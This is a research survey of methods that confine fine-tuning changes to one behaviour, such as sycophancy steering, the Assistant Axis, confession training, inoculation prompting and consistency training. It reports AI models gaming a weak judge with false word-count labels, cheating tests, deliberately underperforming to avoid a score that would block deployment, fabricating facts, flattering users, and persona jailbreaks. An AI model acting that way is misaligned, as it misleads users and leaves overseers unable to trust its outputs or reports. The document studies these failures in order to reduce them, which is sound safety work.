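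Research on sycophancy provides evidence that different failures can have separate internal machinery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviours that could be mixed up in a single score. Sycophantic agreement is agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, genuine agreement is agreeing with a user who says it is 6, and sycophantic praise is telling the user that they are brilliant, whatever their answer. The main experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer, so that agreeing out of ignorance would not count as sycophancy.

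In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosine similarities below 0.2 throughout.

Steering confirmed that the differences affect behaviour. Averaged over the layers, steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and neither of the other two by more than 1.0. The separation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. It was also weaker on harder questions based on TruthfulQA, where steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour about 4.5 times as much as the others.

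In the main experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the models almost never agreed with false claims before steering. The experiments therefore showed that steering could add sycophantic agreement without changing genuine agreement, whereas developers usually want to remove sycophantic agreement.

Buchan tested removal and got less encouraging results. He gave Llama-3-8B both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, and asked if it agreed. On seven topics, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took. Steering the model away from agreement reduced its agreement on those topics by 89%, but also reduced its agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. An evaluation that used only false statements would not have shown this second drop, because the model already rejected false statements.

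The model's activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along mostly different directions, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. According to Buchan, the difference could be detected in the activations, but this method could not steer the two kinds separately.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Buchan built one direction from all agreement and all disagreement, so it was bound to capture agreement in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a separate direction for each behaviour and included the other behaviours among the contrasting examples. Buchan also steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found a single signal for both kinds of agreement in early layers. Steering at layer 24 had almost no effect in Buchan's model, so steering at a later layer would not have easily solved the problem.

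A shop looking for a fabrication direction would need to choose its examples with similar care. If the correct answers were short quotations from the policy and the invented ones were long and friendly, the direction would partly measure length and warmth. Subtracting it might make the assistant curt without making it more accurate.

### Personality traits

Directions for personality traits also seem to be fairly separate. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, extracted ten directions, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions (for example, outgoing and solitary). They prompted a model to show or suppress each trait and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Most of the directions from different dimensions were approximately at right angles.

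Feng and colleagues also combined the directions. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both traits on an adapted personality questionnaire, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept the model outgoing but made it less agreeable. Steering had less effect on some traits. A judge model rated the unsteered model 93.5 out of 100 for dependability, and steering could not raise this much. Strong steering towards self-interest raised that trait only from 7.7 to 20.8, which they attribute to safety training.

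One exception was that the "nervous" and "careless" directions overlapped, perhaps because texts about anxious people often describe them making mistakes. Carelessness could affect accuracy, so changing how nervous a support assistant sounds might also cause more errors, as a change in tone did in the warmth study. The personality tests didn't measure factual accuracy, so this is only a possibility.

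*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined pairs of trait directions and found that two traits weakened each other only if the model didn't normally show either but could be steered into both. Traits that the model already showed by default stayed stable. If this also holds for training, a role that the model already plays well should be less vulnerable to interference than one it has only just learned.

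Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes separate directions for hallucination, sycophancy and "evil", and steering a model with the hallucination direction made it invent information. Separate directions aren't necessarily at right angles, because the contrasting answers used to find the hallucination direction and those used to find the sycophancy direction could easily differ in some of the same ways.

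### Training a few neurons

If a fault depends on a small set of neurons, training only those might leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues tried this in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe to recognise sycophantic answers from sparse-autoencoder features in several layers. They then traced the probe's largest weights to about 3% of the feed-forward neurons and fine-tuned only those on non-sycophantic answers, with a KL penalty to limit other changes.

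The table shows how often each model chose the answer that matched the user's stated view, on questions about three subjects.

| Model | Language research | Philosophy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 91.3% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 50.0% | 50.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, before | 98.6% | 98.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, after | 83.4% | 60.8% | 86.1% |

The paper describes the method as reducing sycophancy on all three sets, but political sycophancy rose in both models. Both also became more likely to accept delusional statements in another test. The scores near 50% are ambiguous, because a model would get them if it stopped being influenced by the user's opinion or if it started choosing at random.

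Changing only a few neurons still affected more than one kind of sycophancy. O'Brien and colleagues didn't report tests of factual accuracy or general ability, and they warn that training so few neurons can easily go too far and make a model forget other things. They also didn't train a random 3% of neurons for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the choice of neurons contributed to the results.

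### The Assistant Axis

The most relevant direction for identity is the one Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and hive. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role. They then averaged the activations for each role, using only responses in which the model had really adopted it.

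They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters to roles like the ordinary assistant. The axis itself is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles, and it closely matched this direction.

Steering away from the assistant end produced both identity loss and a kind of fabrication. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, the unsteered Qwen named its developer, while the steered version said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, the steered version called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. However, these invented facts are about the speaker, and making them up is part of playing a human character. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the steered models also invented more facts about the world.

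Moving away from the assistant end also made harmful behaviour more likely, but not inevitable. Across the roles, a model's position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered a harmful question on the next turn. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its default character better than it measures which character the model has adopted.

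To stabilise the character, they used activation capping, which acts only when the reading on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading. If τ is 2 and the reading is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 along the axis. If the reading is 3, the formula changes nothing. This method is gentler than ordinary steering, which pushes every activation by the same amount even when the model is behaving normally.

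Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, which means many would still succeed with it. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and some rose slightly. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the trade-off between safety and capability might be a little worse on new ones.

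In a few long conversations, capping also reduced sycophancy. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped Qwen encouraged the belief, while the capped version answered more cautiously. The same correction to the model's character improved a second behaviour, which would be consistent with a shared cause, but Lu and colleagues picked these conversations as illustrations.

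Capping may have a side effect that the four benchmarks couldn't measure. It holds a model near its default character, but a shop wants its assistant to have a different one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that assigned characters tend to fade towards the default in long conversations, so capping could stop the shop's assistant from claiming to be human but do nothing to help it keep its assigned name, or even make the name easier to lose. The capped Qwen could still take on an assigned role in one of the examples, which suggests that the problem need not be severe.

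The general-knowledge test doesn't establish what happens to fabrication either, because it measures whether the model answers exam questions correctly, not whether it invents policies. Capping changes activations while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't a training method.

### Directions that depend on the persona

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that the direction for a trait differs with the persona the model is playing. The researchers extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness from the default assistant, then again while the model played other personas. The differences between directions matched differences in how steering changed behaviour and in how well probes detected the trait. These results challenge the assumption made so far that each direction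 is a fixed property of the model.

A fabrication probe calibrated while the shop's assistant is in role might therefore work badly once the assistant has lost its role. If the fabrication direction turned by 60 degrees when the role changed, the old probe would pick up only half of the signal. A correction could fail in the same way, just when the customer was talking to "another company's chatbot". The study concerns traits in general, so the size of the change for fabrication is unknown.

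In a related experiment, Buchan kept the steering direction the same and changed the prompt. The side effect on factual answers depended on the character that the prompt set up. In most of his tests, he instructed the model to talk like a friend. Under that prompt, steering at a moderate strength reduced agreement with correct facts by only 3%. With a neutral prompt, agreement fell from 100% to 70%.

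Identity and fabrication could therefore have separate directions and still be hard to correct separately. A developer could reduce the risk of changing one while correcting the other by collecting fabrication examples from conversations in and out of role, and testing any correction on both kinds of conversation.

### From overlap to training

Overlap makes a side effect of training likely but not certain. Steering forces the same change on every token, whether or not it helps the answer. Training adjusts many weights at once and can avoid the overlap, provided that the data or the objective penalises the side effect. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, found the same shared heads in the model that they later fine-tuned without loss of refusal.

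Training can also create side effects between behaviours that looked separate beforehand, because it changes the layers that read the activations and may move the directions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* leaves open whether its map of traits survives fine-tuning. Comparing a model's features before and after training can show what moved, but only once training is done. The shop would therefore still have to count invented policies in the trained assistant's replies, whatever angle it had measured between the role and fabrication directions.

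## Training methods meant to confine a change to one behaviour

Several training methods are meant to avoid side effects by confining a change to one behaviour. One gives that behaviour its own reward. Others tie the unwanted behaviour to a special context, limit how much the model can change, or block certain internal features during training.

### A separate reward for honesty

COVER and GDPO change how several rewards combine, but all the rewards still act on the same answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains honesty through a second output. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a confession. This report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy,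 and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

The model therefore loses no reward by admitting a fault. If the shop's assistant invents a 60-day limit and a careless judge rewards the answer, the assistant keeps that reward and can earn a second one by reporting that no document supported the limit.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke faults such as hallucination, cheating and broken instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just the bad ones, so if a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, 22% of the misbehaviour would have gone unreported.

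*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which deliberately used a weak judge for both the main answers and the confessions. The tasks required an exact number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label its sentences "(12)" or "(18)" regardless of their actual length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until they disclosed almost all of the model's failures.

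Barak and colleagues argue that this happens because honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can prove that it cheated by pointing to the code it used to cheat. If the judge accepts that proof more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a false one.

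Critics object that this argument fails when lies are hard to check. Suppose the judge notices a missing admission in only 1% of cases but misunderstands and rejects an honest explanation in 10%. The model is then rewarded 99% of the time for silence and 90% for honesty, so training favours silence. The shop would have this problem if its judge had no copy of the returns policy, because "my answer followed the policy" would be as hard to check as the answer itself. It would help to give the judge more information or computing power than the model has. Developers could also plant known faults in the training tasks, but honesty about those faults might not carry over to others.

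Confessions also work poorly for sincere mistakes. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, as when the model didn't realise it had made an error. An assistant that had wrongly learned 60 days as the shop's rule would report that its answer was correct. An assistant that had slipped out of its role might find that easier to report, because its name and job are among the instructions it has to check.

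Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, improved training run. Confessions about good answers were mostly accurate before this training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had broken an instruction rather than say it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which covered deliberate underperformance. In most of the apparent failures on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a score that would rule out its deployment.

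OpenAI writes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." The shop's staff could use them to find invented policies, but the customer would still receive the wrong answer unless the system checked the confession before sending the answer.

Training a model to confess can reward the confession separately from the main answer, but it still updates the weights that produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory change the main answers. Its own method puts the honest reviewer in a LoRA adapter that is switched off while the model writes its answer, so training the reviewer can neither harm nor improve that answer.

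### Asking for the fault during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. The developer hopes the model will link the behaviour to the instruction instead of learning it as a default.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote solutions to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned to answer in Spanish and to write in capitals. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" added. Tested without that prompt, the new model almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals.

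Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change. This matches Wang and colleagues' simplified account, in which training pushes less towards an answer the more likely the model already is to give it. Suppose the shop's transcripts are accurate but flattering, and its model would flatter in 10% of replies. The push towards flattery has a strength of 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. If an instruction to flatter raises the probability to 80%, the strength falls to 0.2.

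Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment, using three datasets, one of which was insecure code. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. For insecure code, a control prompt with similar wording that didn't mention any flaws gave no protection. The method may also work at a larger scale. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning.

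*Inoculation Prompting*, by a second team (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on sycophancy. The team trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user offered a correct solution to a mathematics problem and the model praised the user and agreed. Because the user was always right in training, the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to treat the user as correct reduced this problem for most of the wordings tested, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the trained task.

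The exact wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Training with instructions to praise the user made the model praise less, but mostly didn't stop it from agreeing with errors. This fits the evidence from model internals that praise and agreement have different directions, and it means the instruction has to name the specific fault the developer wants to remove.

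Inoculation had side effects in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. Both became more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to, and one also complied more often with harmful requests in general.

### Other explanations and hidden triggers

Inoculation prompting uses different prompts in training and testing, and this difference alone can hide a behaviour, whatever the training prompt says. Riché and Warncke (2026) examined this problem in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If every training example includes the same sentence, the model can learn to show its new habits mainly when that sentence is present. A test without the sentence would then show less of every new habit, including the wanted ones.

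One study repeated seven experiments from the two 2025 papers and added two variants. In seven of the nine cases, an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about honey or Venus, also suppressed some of what the model had learned. In six, the inoculation prompt suppressed the wanted behaviour as well as the unwanted one. Using thousands of paraphrases instead of one fixed prompt often restored the wanted behaviour, but it usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour too.

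These results account for only part of the effect. Irrelevant prompts did little in the original experiments, and in the Spanish experiment Riché and Warncke found that such prompts slightly strengthened both habits. Each of their results also comes from a single training run. They conclude that when the method works well, most of the benefit is real inoculation. A shop that tries the method should also train a control version with an irrelevant sentence in place of the inoculation prompt.

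A behaviour that depends on a prompt can also come back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose fine-tuning could lead them to identify as Adolf Hitler. The inoculation prompt asked for the kind of reply a well-known 20th-century person might have given to a personal question. None of the inoculated models identified as Hitler when tested without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Slight paraphrases of the prompt also brought the identity back.

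Some other prompts didn't bring the identity back but clearly increased misaligned answers. A developer who tested these models only by asking who they were would have missed this increase. With a different inoculation prompt, the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 11% to 6%.

Ordinary words can act as triggers even when the inoculation prompts use an invented one. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the misalignment rate on one set of questions rose from 21% by default to 38% when the prompt suggested a sandbox and 43% when it suggested a simulation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to revive a behaviour when they put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training. Similar wording was a weaker predictor, so a list of banned phrases wouldn't be a reliable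 safeguard.

One partial remedy is to omit the inoculation prompt from some examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared training in which every example had the inoculation prompt with training in which a clean 5% had an ordinary assistant prompt instead. Averaged over six experiments, the second method preserved more of the wanted behaviour and produced less of the unwanted behaviour, though in one experiment it produced more of the unwanted behaviour.

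Riché and colleagues replace the prompt in inoculation prompting with a temporary adapter. They train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone, freeze it, train a second adapter on the real task, and then discard the first. Prereq-Tune used a similar arrangement, but its temporary adapter held facts. An adapter can supply behaviour that a prompt can't, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it. The plain version of the method left far fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting did. But over nine experiments it kept less of the wanted behaviour, and the uncertainty around the averages was large.

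### Limiting how far the model can move

A developer can restrict change in general, without naming a fault in advance. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on the same tasks, with the same adapters and training budgets. They were ordinary SFT, DPO, inoculation prompting, conditional fine-tuning (which puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt), training with a KL penalty added to the loss, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO).

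ORPO combines imitation with a preference comparison. In the form used here, training minimises

imitation loss on the preferred answer − λ · log σ(Δ)

where Δ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. DPO has no imitation term. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 20% to 10% while the rejected one falls from 10% to 1%. The comparison has improved, from 2 to 1 to 10 to 1, even though the preferred answer has become rarer. ORPO's imitation term counts against such a change.

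The study measured "persona drift" with questions about the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. A higher score means the model more often gives the answer a person with these traits would give. This differs from identity loss, because an assistant could reject every manipulative statement and still present itself as another company's chatbot.

The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with budgets of up to 800,000 tokens. With small budgets, the persona scores hardly moved. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, they rose clearly with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting. ORPO and KL-regularised training produced no statistically significant drift at any budget. TruthfulQA scores stayed mostly stable, so the models' expressed character could change without a matching loss of accuracy on that test.

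ORPO's stability came with weaker learning. At 800,000 tokens, its accuracy on GSM8K was 60.0%, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the gains from KL-regularised training as more conservative too, but give no figure for that budget. A model that has learned less of its task may also have changed less in other ways, so comparing the objectives at equal accuracy would be fairer.

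The training data also weren't fully matched, because DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers marked as rejected and ordinary SFT didn't. This difference can't fully explain the results, since DPO drifted even with these examples and KL-regularised training stayed stable without them.

The results for jailbreaks are less consistent. At 800,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded at similar rates against the ORPO model (8.7%) and the inoculated one (9.3%). Averaged over all budgets on GSM8K, they succeeded most often against the KL-regularised models, at 11.5%, the highest rate of the six objectives, compared with 8.5% for SFT and 6.8% for ORPO. Yet the paper describes KL regularisation as limiting the growth of this vulnerability. On the other three datasets, the averages were too close to distinguish the objectives.

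A general limit on change also holds back changes that the developer wants. In the nine experiments by Riché and colleagues, KL regularisation performed worst overall, even though they chose the best of three penalty strengths for each experiment. Their tests required the wanted behaviour to carry over to new kinds of conversation, and the penalty discouraged this as well as unwanted changes. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues found that a heavier penalty slowed the learning of new facts in self-distillation. A shop's assistant has to keep its name in conversations unlike its training examples, so a strong penalty could stop role training from working.

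### The same answer despite irrelevant cues

Consistency training limits change by using the model's own answers as the target. The developer writes each question in two versions. The clean version might ask how long a customer has to return an opened kettle. The wrapped version adds a cue that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's belief that the limit is 60 days. The model answers the clean version, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped version.

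Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), with one of their own that works on activations. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is an activation in the model under training and h₀ is the matching activation in the original model. The average covers all layers and the words that both versions share at the end. Before training anything, they tested the idea by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped questions. The share of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%.

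Irpan and colleagues then trained five models, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, but BCT worked better against jailbreaks. BCT didn't lower MMLU scores, and raised them slightly in two models. The researchers also trained each model on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. This training did worse than BCT on both sycophancy and MMLU, except in the smallest model, where the two tied on sycophancy. That result fits the suggestion that ShareGPT's original replies harmed accuracy because weaker models wrote them.

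*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a form of identity loss. If a conversation opens with enough harmless facts about a person's life, a model may start to answer as that person. The researchers trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 examples in which such facts described Hitler and the target was the model's normal answer. They mixed in 200 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's abilities, then tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures, 43 of whom were absent from the training.

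BCT completely stopped the model from adopting other identities. A version that matched the activations of the feed-forward layers did too, but unlike BCT, it also made the model behave worse in benign cases. BCT therefore comes close to a targeted fix for identity loss, at least for this kind of cue in this model. However, all the methods, including BCT, failed when the facts came after the question.

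General ability hardly changed on small samples from MMLU and a conversation benchmark, but these results don't show whether the model invented more facts. The shop would also need its assistant to accept one assigned identity and ignore others. It could include its own instructions in both versions of each question, so that the target answer is already in role.

Gautam and colleagues also checked whether training against one fault changed others. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B, and lower is better in every column. The last column shows how much harmful compliance rises when an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

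| Training | Sycophancy, relative to the original | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Effect of attacker's opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy and frustration but not jailbreak success on this test. Training against frustration made jailbreaks much more successful. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Calmness doesn't always have this side effect, since the joyful Gemma model that Jhaveri and colleagues trained also misbehaved less.

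BCT also weakened inoculation's hidden triggers. Gautam and colleagues took inoculated models, restored the inoculation prompt and trained the models to answer as they did without it. Misalignment under the prompt dropped to nearly zero in three models, and paraphrases of the prompt also lost much of their effect.

A weakness of consistency training is that the clean answer may be wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven consistency methods on models deliberately given one of four faults. ACT reduced cheating on tasks by 55.2 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17.2 points, but increased sycophancy by 18.8 points. BCT's results were similar, although its 10-point increase in sycophancy could be due to chance.

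This is consistent with the 2025 results. Those models usually gave good answers to clean questions, whereas Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often showed the fault even on clean questions, so training copied it. Earlier preference training seems to protect against the problem. In a comparison of Llama models, training on self-generated answers made the base versions 19.8 points more sycophantic and left the chat versions almost unchanged.

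Compliance with harmful requests, which the training did not target, also increased. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures it, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. If the shop's assistant already invents a 60-day limit when a customer asks a neutral question, consistency training would teach it to repeat that limit to everyone. The shop should therefore correct the assistant's facts before using consistency training.

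### Blocking a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) works on the model's internal features. The developer finds the directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout training:

h′ = h − Σ ⟨h, vᵢ⟩ vᵢ

Here the vᵢ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the concept, and ⟨h, vᵢ⟩ is the component of the activation h along each. If the concept were the single direction (1, 0), an activation of (3, 1) would become (0, 1). With the concept removed, training can't improve the model's answers by relying on it and has to fit the examples another way.

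Preventative steering, which Wang and colleagues used for sycophancy, does the opposite by adding the unwanted feature during training. The refusal-subspace method of Mahmoud and colleagues instead edits the training update to protect a behaviour the developer wants to keep.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its developers tested. They say its main drawback is that each model needs its own sparse autoencoder and a person to interpret the features. In the broader comparison by Riché and colleagues, CAFT did worse on average than inoculation prompting and preventative steering at removing unwanted behaviour while keeping wanted behaviour. They were testing a rival method of their own, and the results varied a lot between experiments.

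Removing the wrong direction can do harm. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a model became misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model reduced the misalignment, but removing one found in a model trained on insecure code increased it. The experiment removed the directions after training, so it isn't a direct test of CAFT, but it suggests that using a "fabrication" direction from a model trained on other data would be unsafe.

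*BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises movement along chosen features instead of removing them. Blocking more features usually reduced both misalignment and performance on the task the model was supposed to learn. If inventing a returns policy uses many of the same features as stating a real one, blocking those features would interfere with correct answers.

Separating features doesn't guarantee that other behaviours stay the same. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that preventative steering against sycophancy and hallucination also changed how three models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait. Earlier support for the method came from stable MMLU scores, which don't measure refusal.

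The table compares the methods. "Other behaviours measured" means behaviours besides the one the method was meant to correct. No experiment measured both lost roles and invented facts in the same trained models.

| Method | What it separates | Other behaviours measured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confessions | The reward for honesty from the reward for the answer | Whether the model admits hallucination, cheating and other faults | Needs a second output and judge, and leaves faults in the answer |
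| Inoculation prompting | The training context from the context of use | Wanted traits, harmful compliance, dark traits, TruthfulQA | Can weaken wanted traits and leave hidden triggers |
| Inoculation adapters | The unwanted trait from the weights kept after training | Wanted traits, coherence, hidden triggers | Needs an extra adapter, and the plain version keeps less of the wanted trait |
| KL-regularised training | Small changes from large ones | Jailbreaks, dark traits, TruthfulQA | Holds back wanted changes too |
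| ORPO | Preferred answers from rejected ones, with imitation as an anchor | Jailbreaks, dark traits, TruthfulQA | Needs rejected answers, and learned less of the task |
| Consistency training | The question from irrelevant cues | MMLU, jailbreaks, frustration, harmful compliance | Copies any fault in the clean answers |
| CAFT | An unwanted concept from the features used in learning | Wanted traits | Needs feature-finding and human interpretation for each model |

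## Before-and-after studies of released and modified models

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing in a model and measured the result. When companies update models that millions of people use, they usually change many things at once, and they sometimes publish what went wrong. Researchers can also compare public versions of a model from before and after a modification. These comparisons are closer to real practice, but they make it harder to tell which change caused a side effect.

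### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

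For such updates, OpenAI trains the model on example answers first, then with reinforcement learning on several rewards. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

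Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose that a flattering reply originally scores 0.20 points less than a plain one, and that two changes each shift this difference by 0.12 in favour of flattery. With either change alone, the flattering reply still scores 0.08 points less, but with both it scores 0.04 points more, and by the covariance law training then makes flattery more common.

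The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model does better on both.

OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but it mostly used them to track progress rather than to block launches. It has since promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to testers' impressions and let volunteers try some versions early. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away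 from flattery. Most of the specific commitments are to score these failures separately, not to train against each one with its own reward.

The episode shows that a serious side effect can get through a large company's release tests, but not that the thumbs-up reward caused this one. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison with a version trained without that reward. The restored model can't serve as this control because it lacked all the changes. Separating the effects of user feedback, memory and fresher data would take eight versions, one for each combination. The account also gives no figures for the rise in flattery, or for any change in fabrication or identity loss.

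### Sycophancy before preference training

The thumbs-up reward fits a common theory that sycophancy comes from training on human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested that theory on SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The developers of these models published checkpoints, which are copies saved after each stage of training.

Yang and colleagues used three tests of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. The opinion test measures how often a model sides with the user's stated views on philosophy, politics and language research. ELEPHANT covers personal advice, and its score averages measures of several habits, such as validating the user's feelings and accepting a doubtful premise. The table shows the scores as percentages, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

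| Test and model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
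| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Each model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training.

That percentage understates the importance of the later stages. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%, so only the excess over 50 indicates sycophancy. After SFT, Tülu 3 had 92% of its later score but only 83% of its later excess over 50. The largest increase in the later stages, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the same test, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, after preference training.

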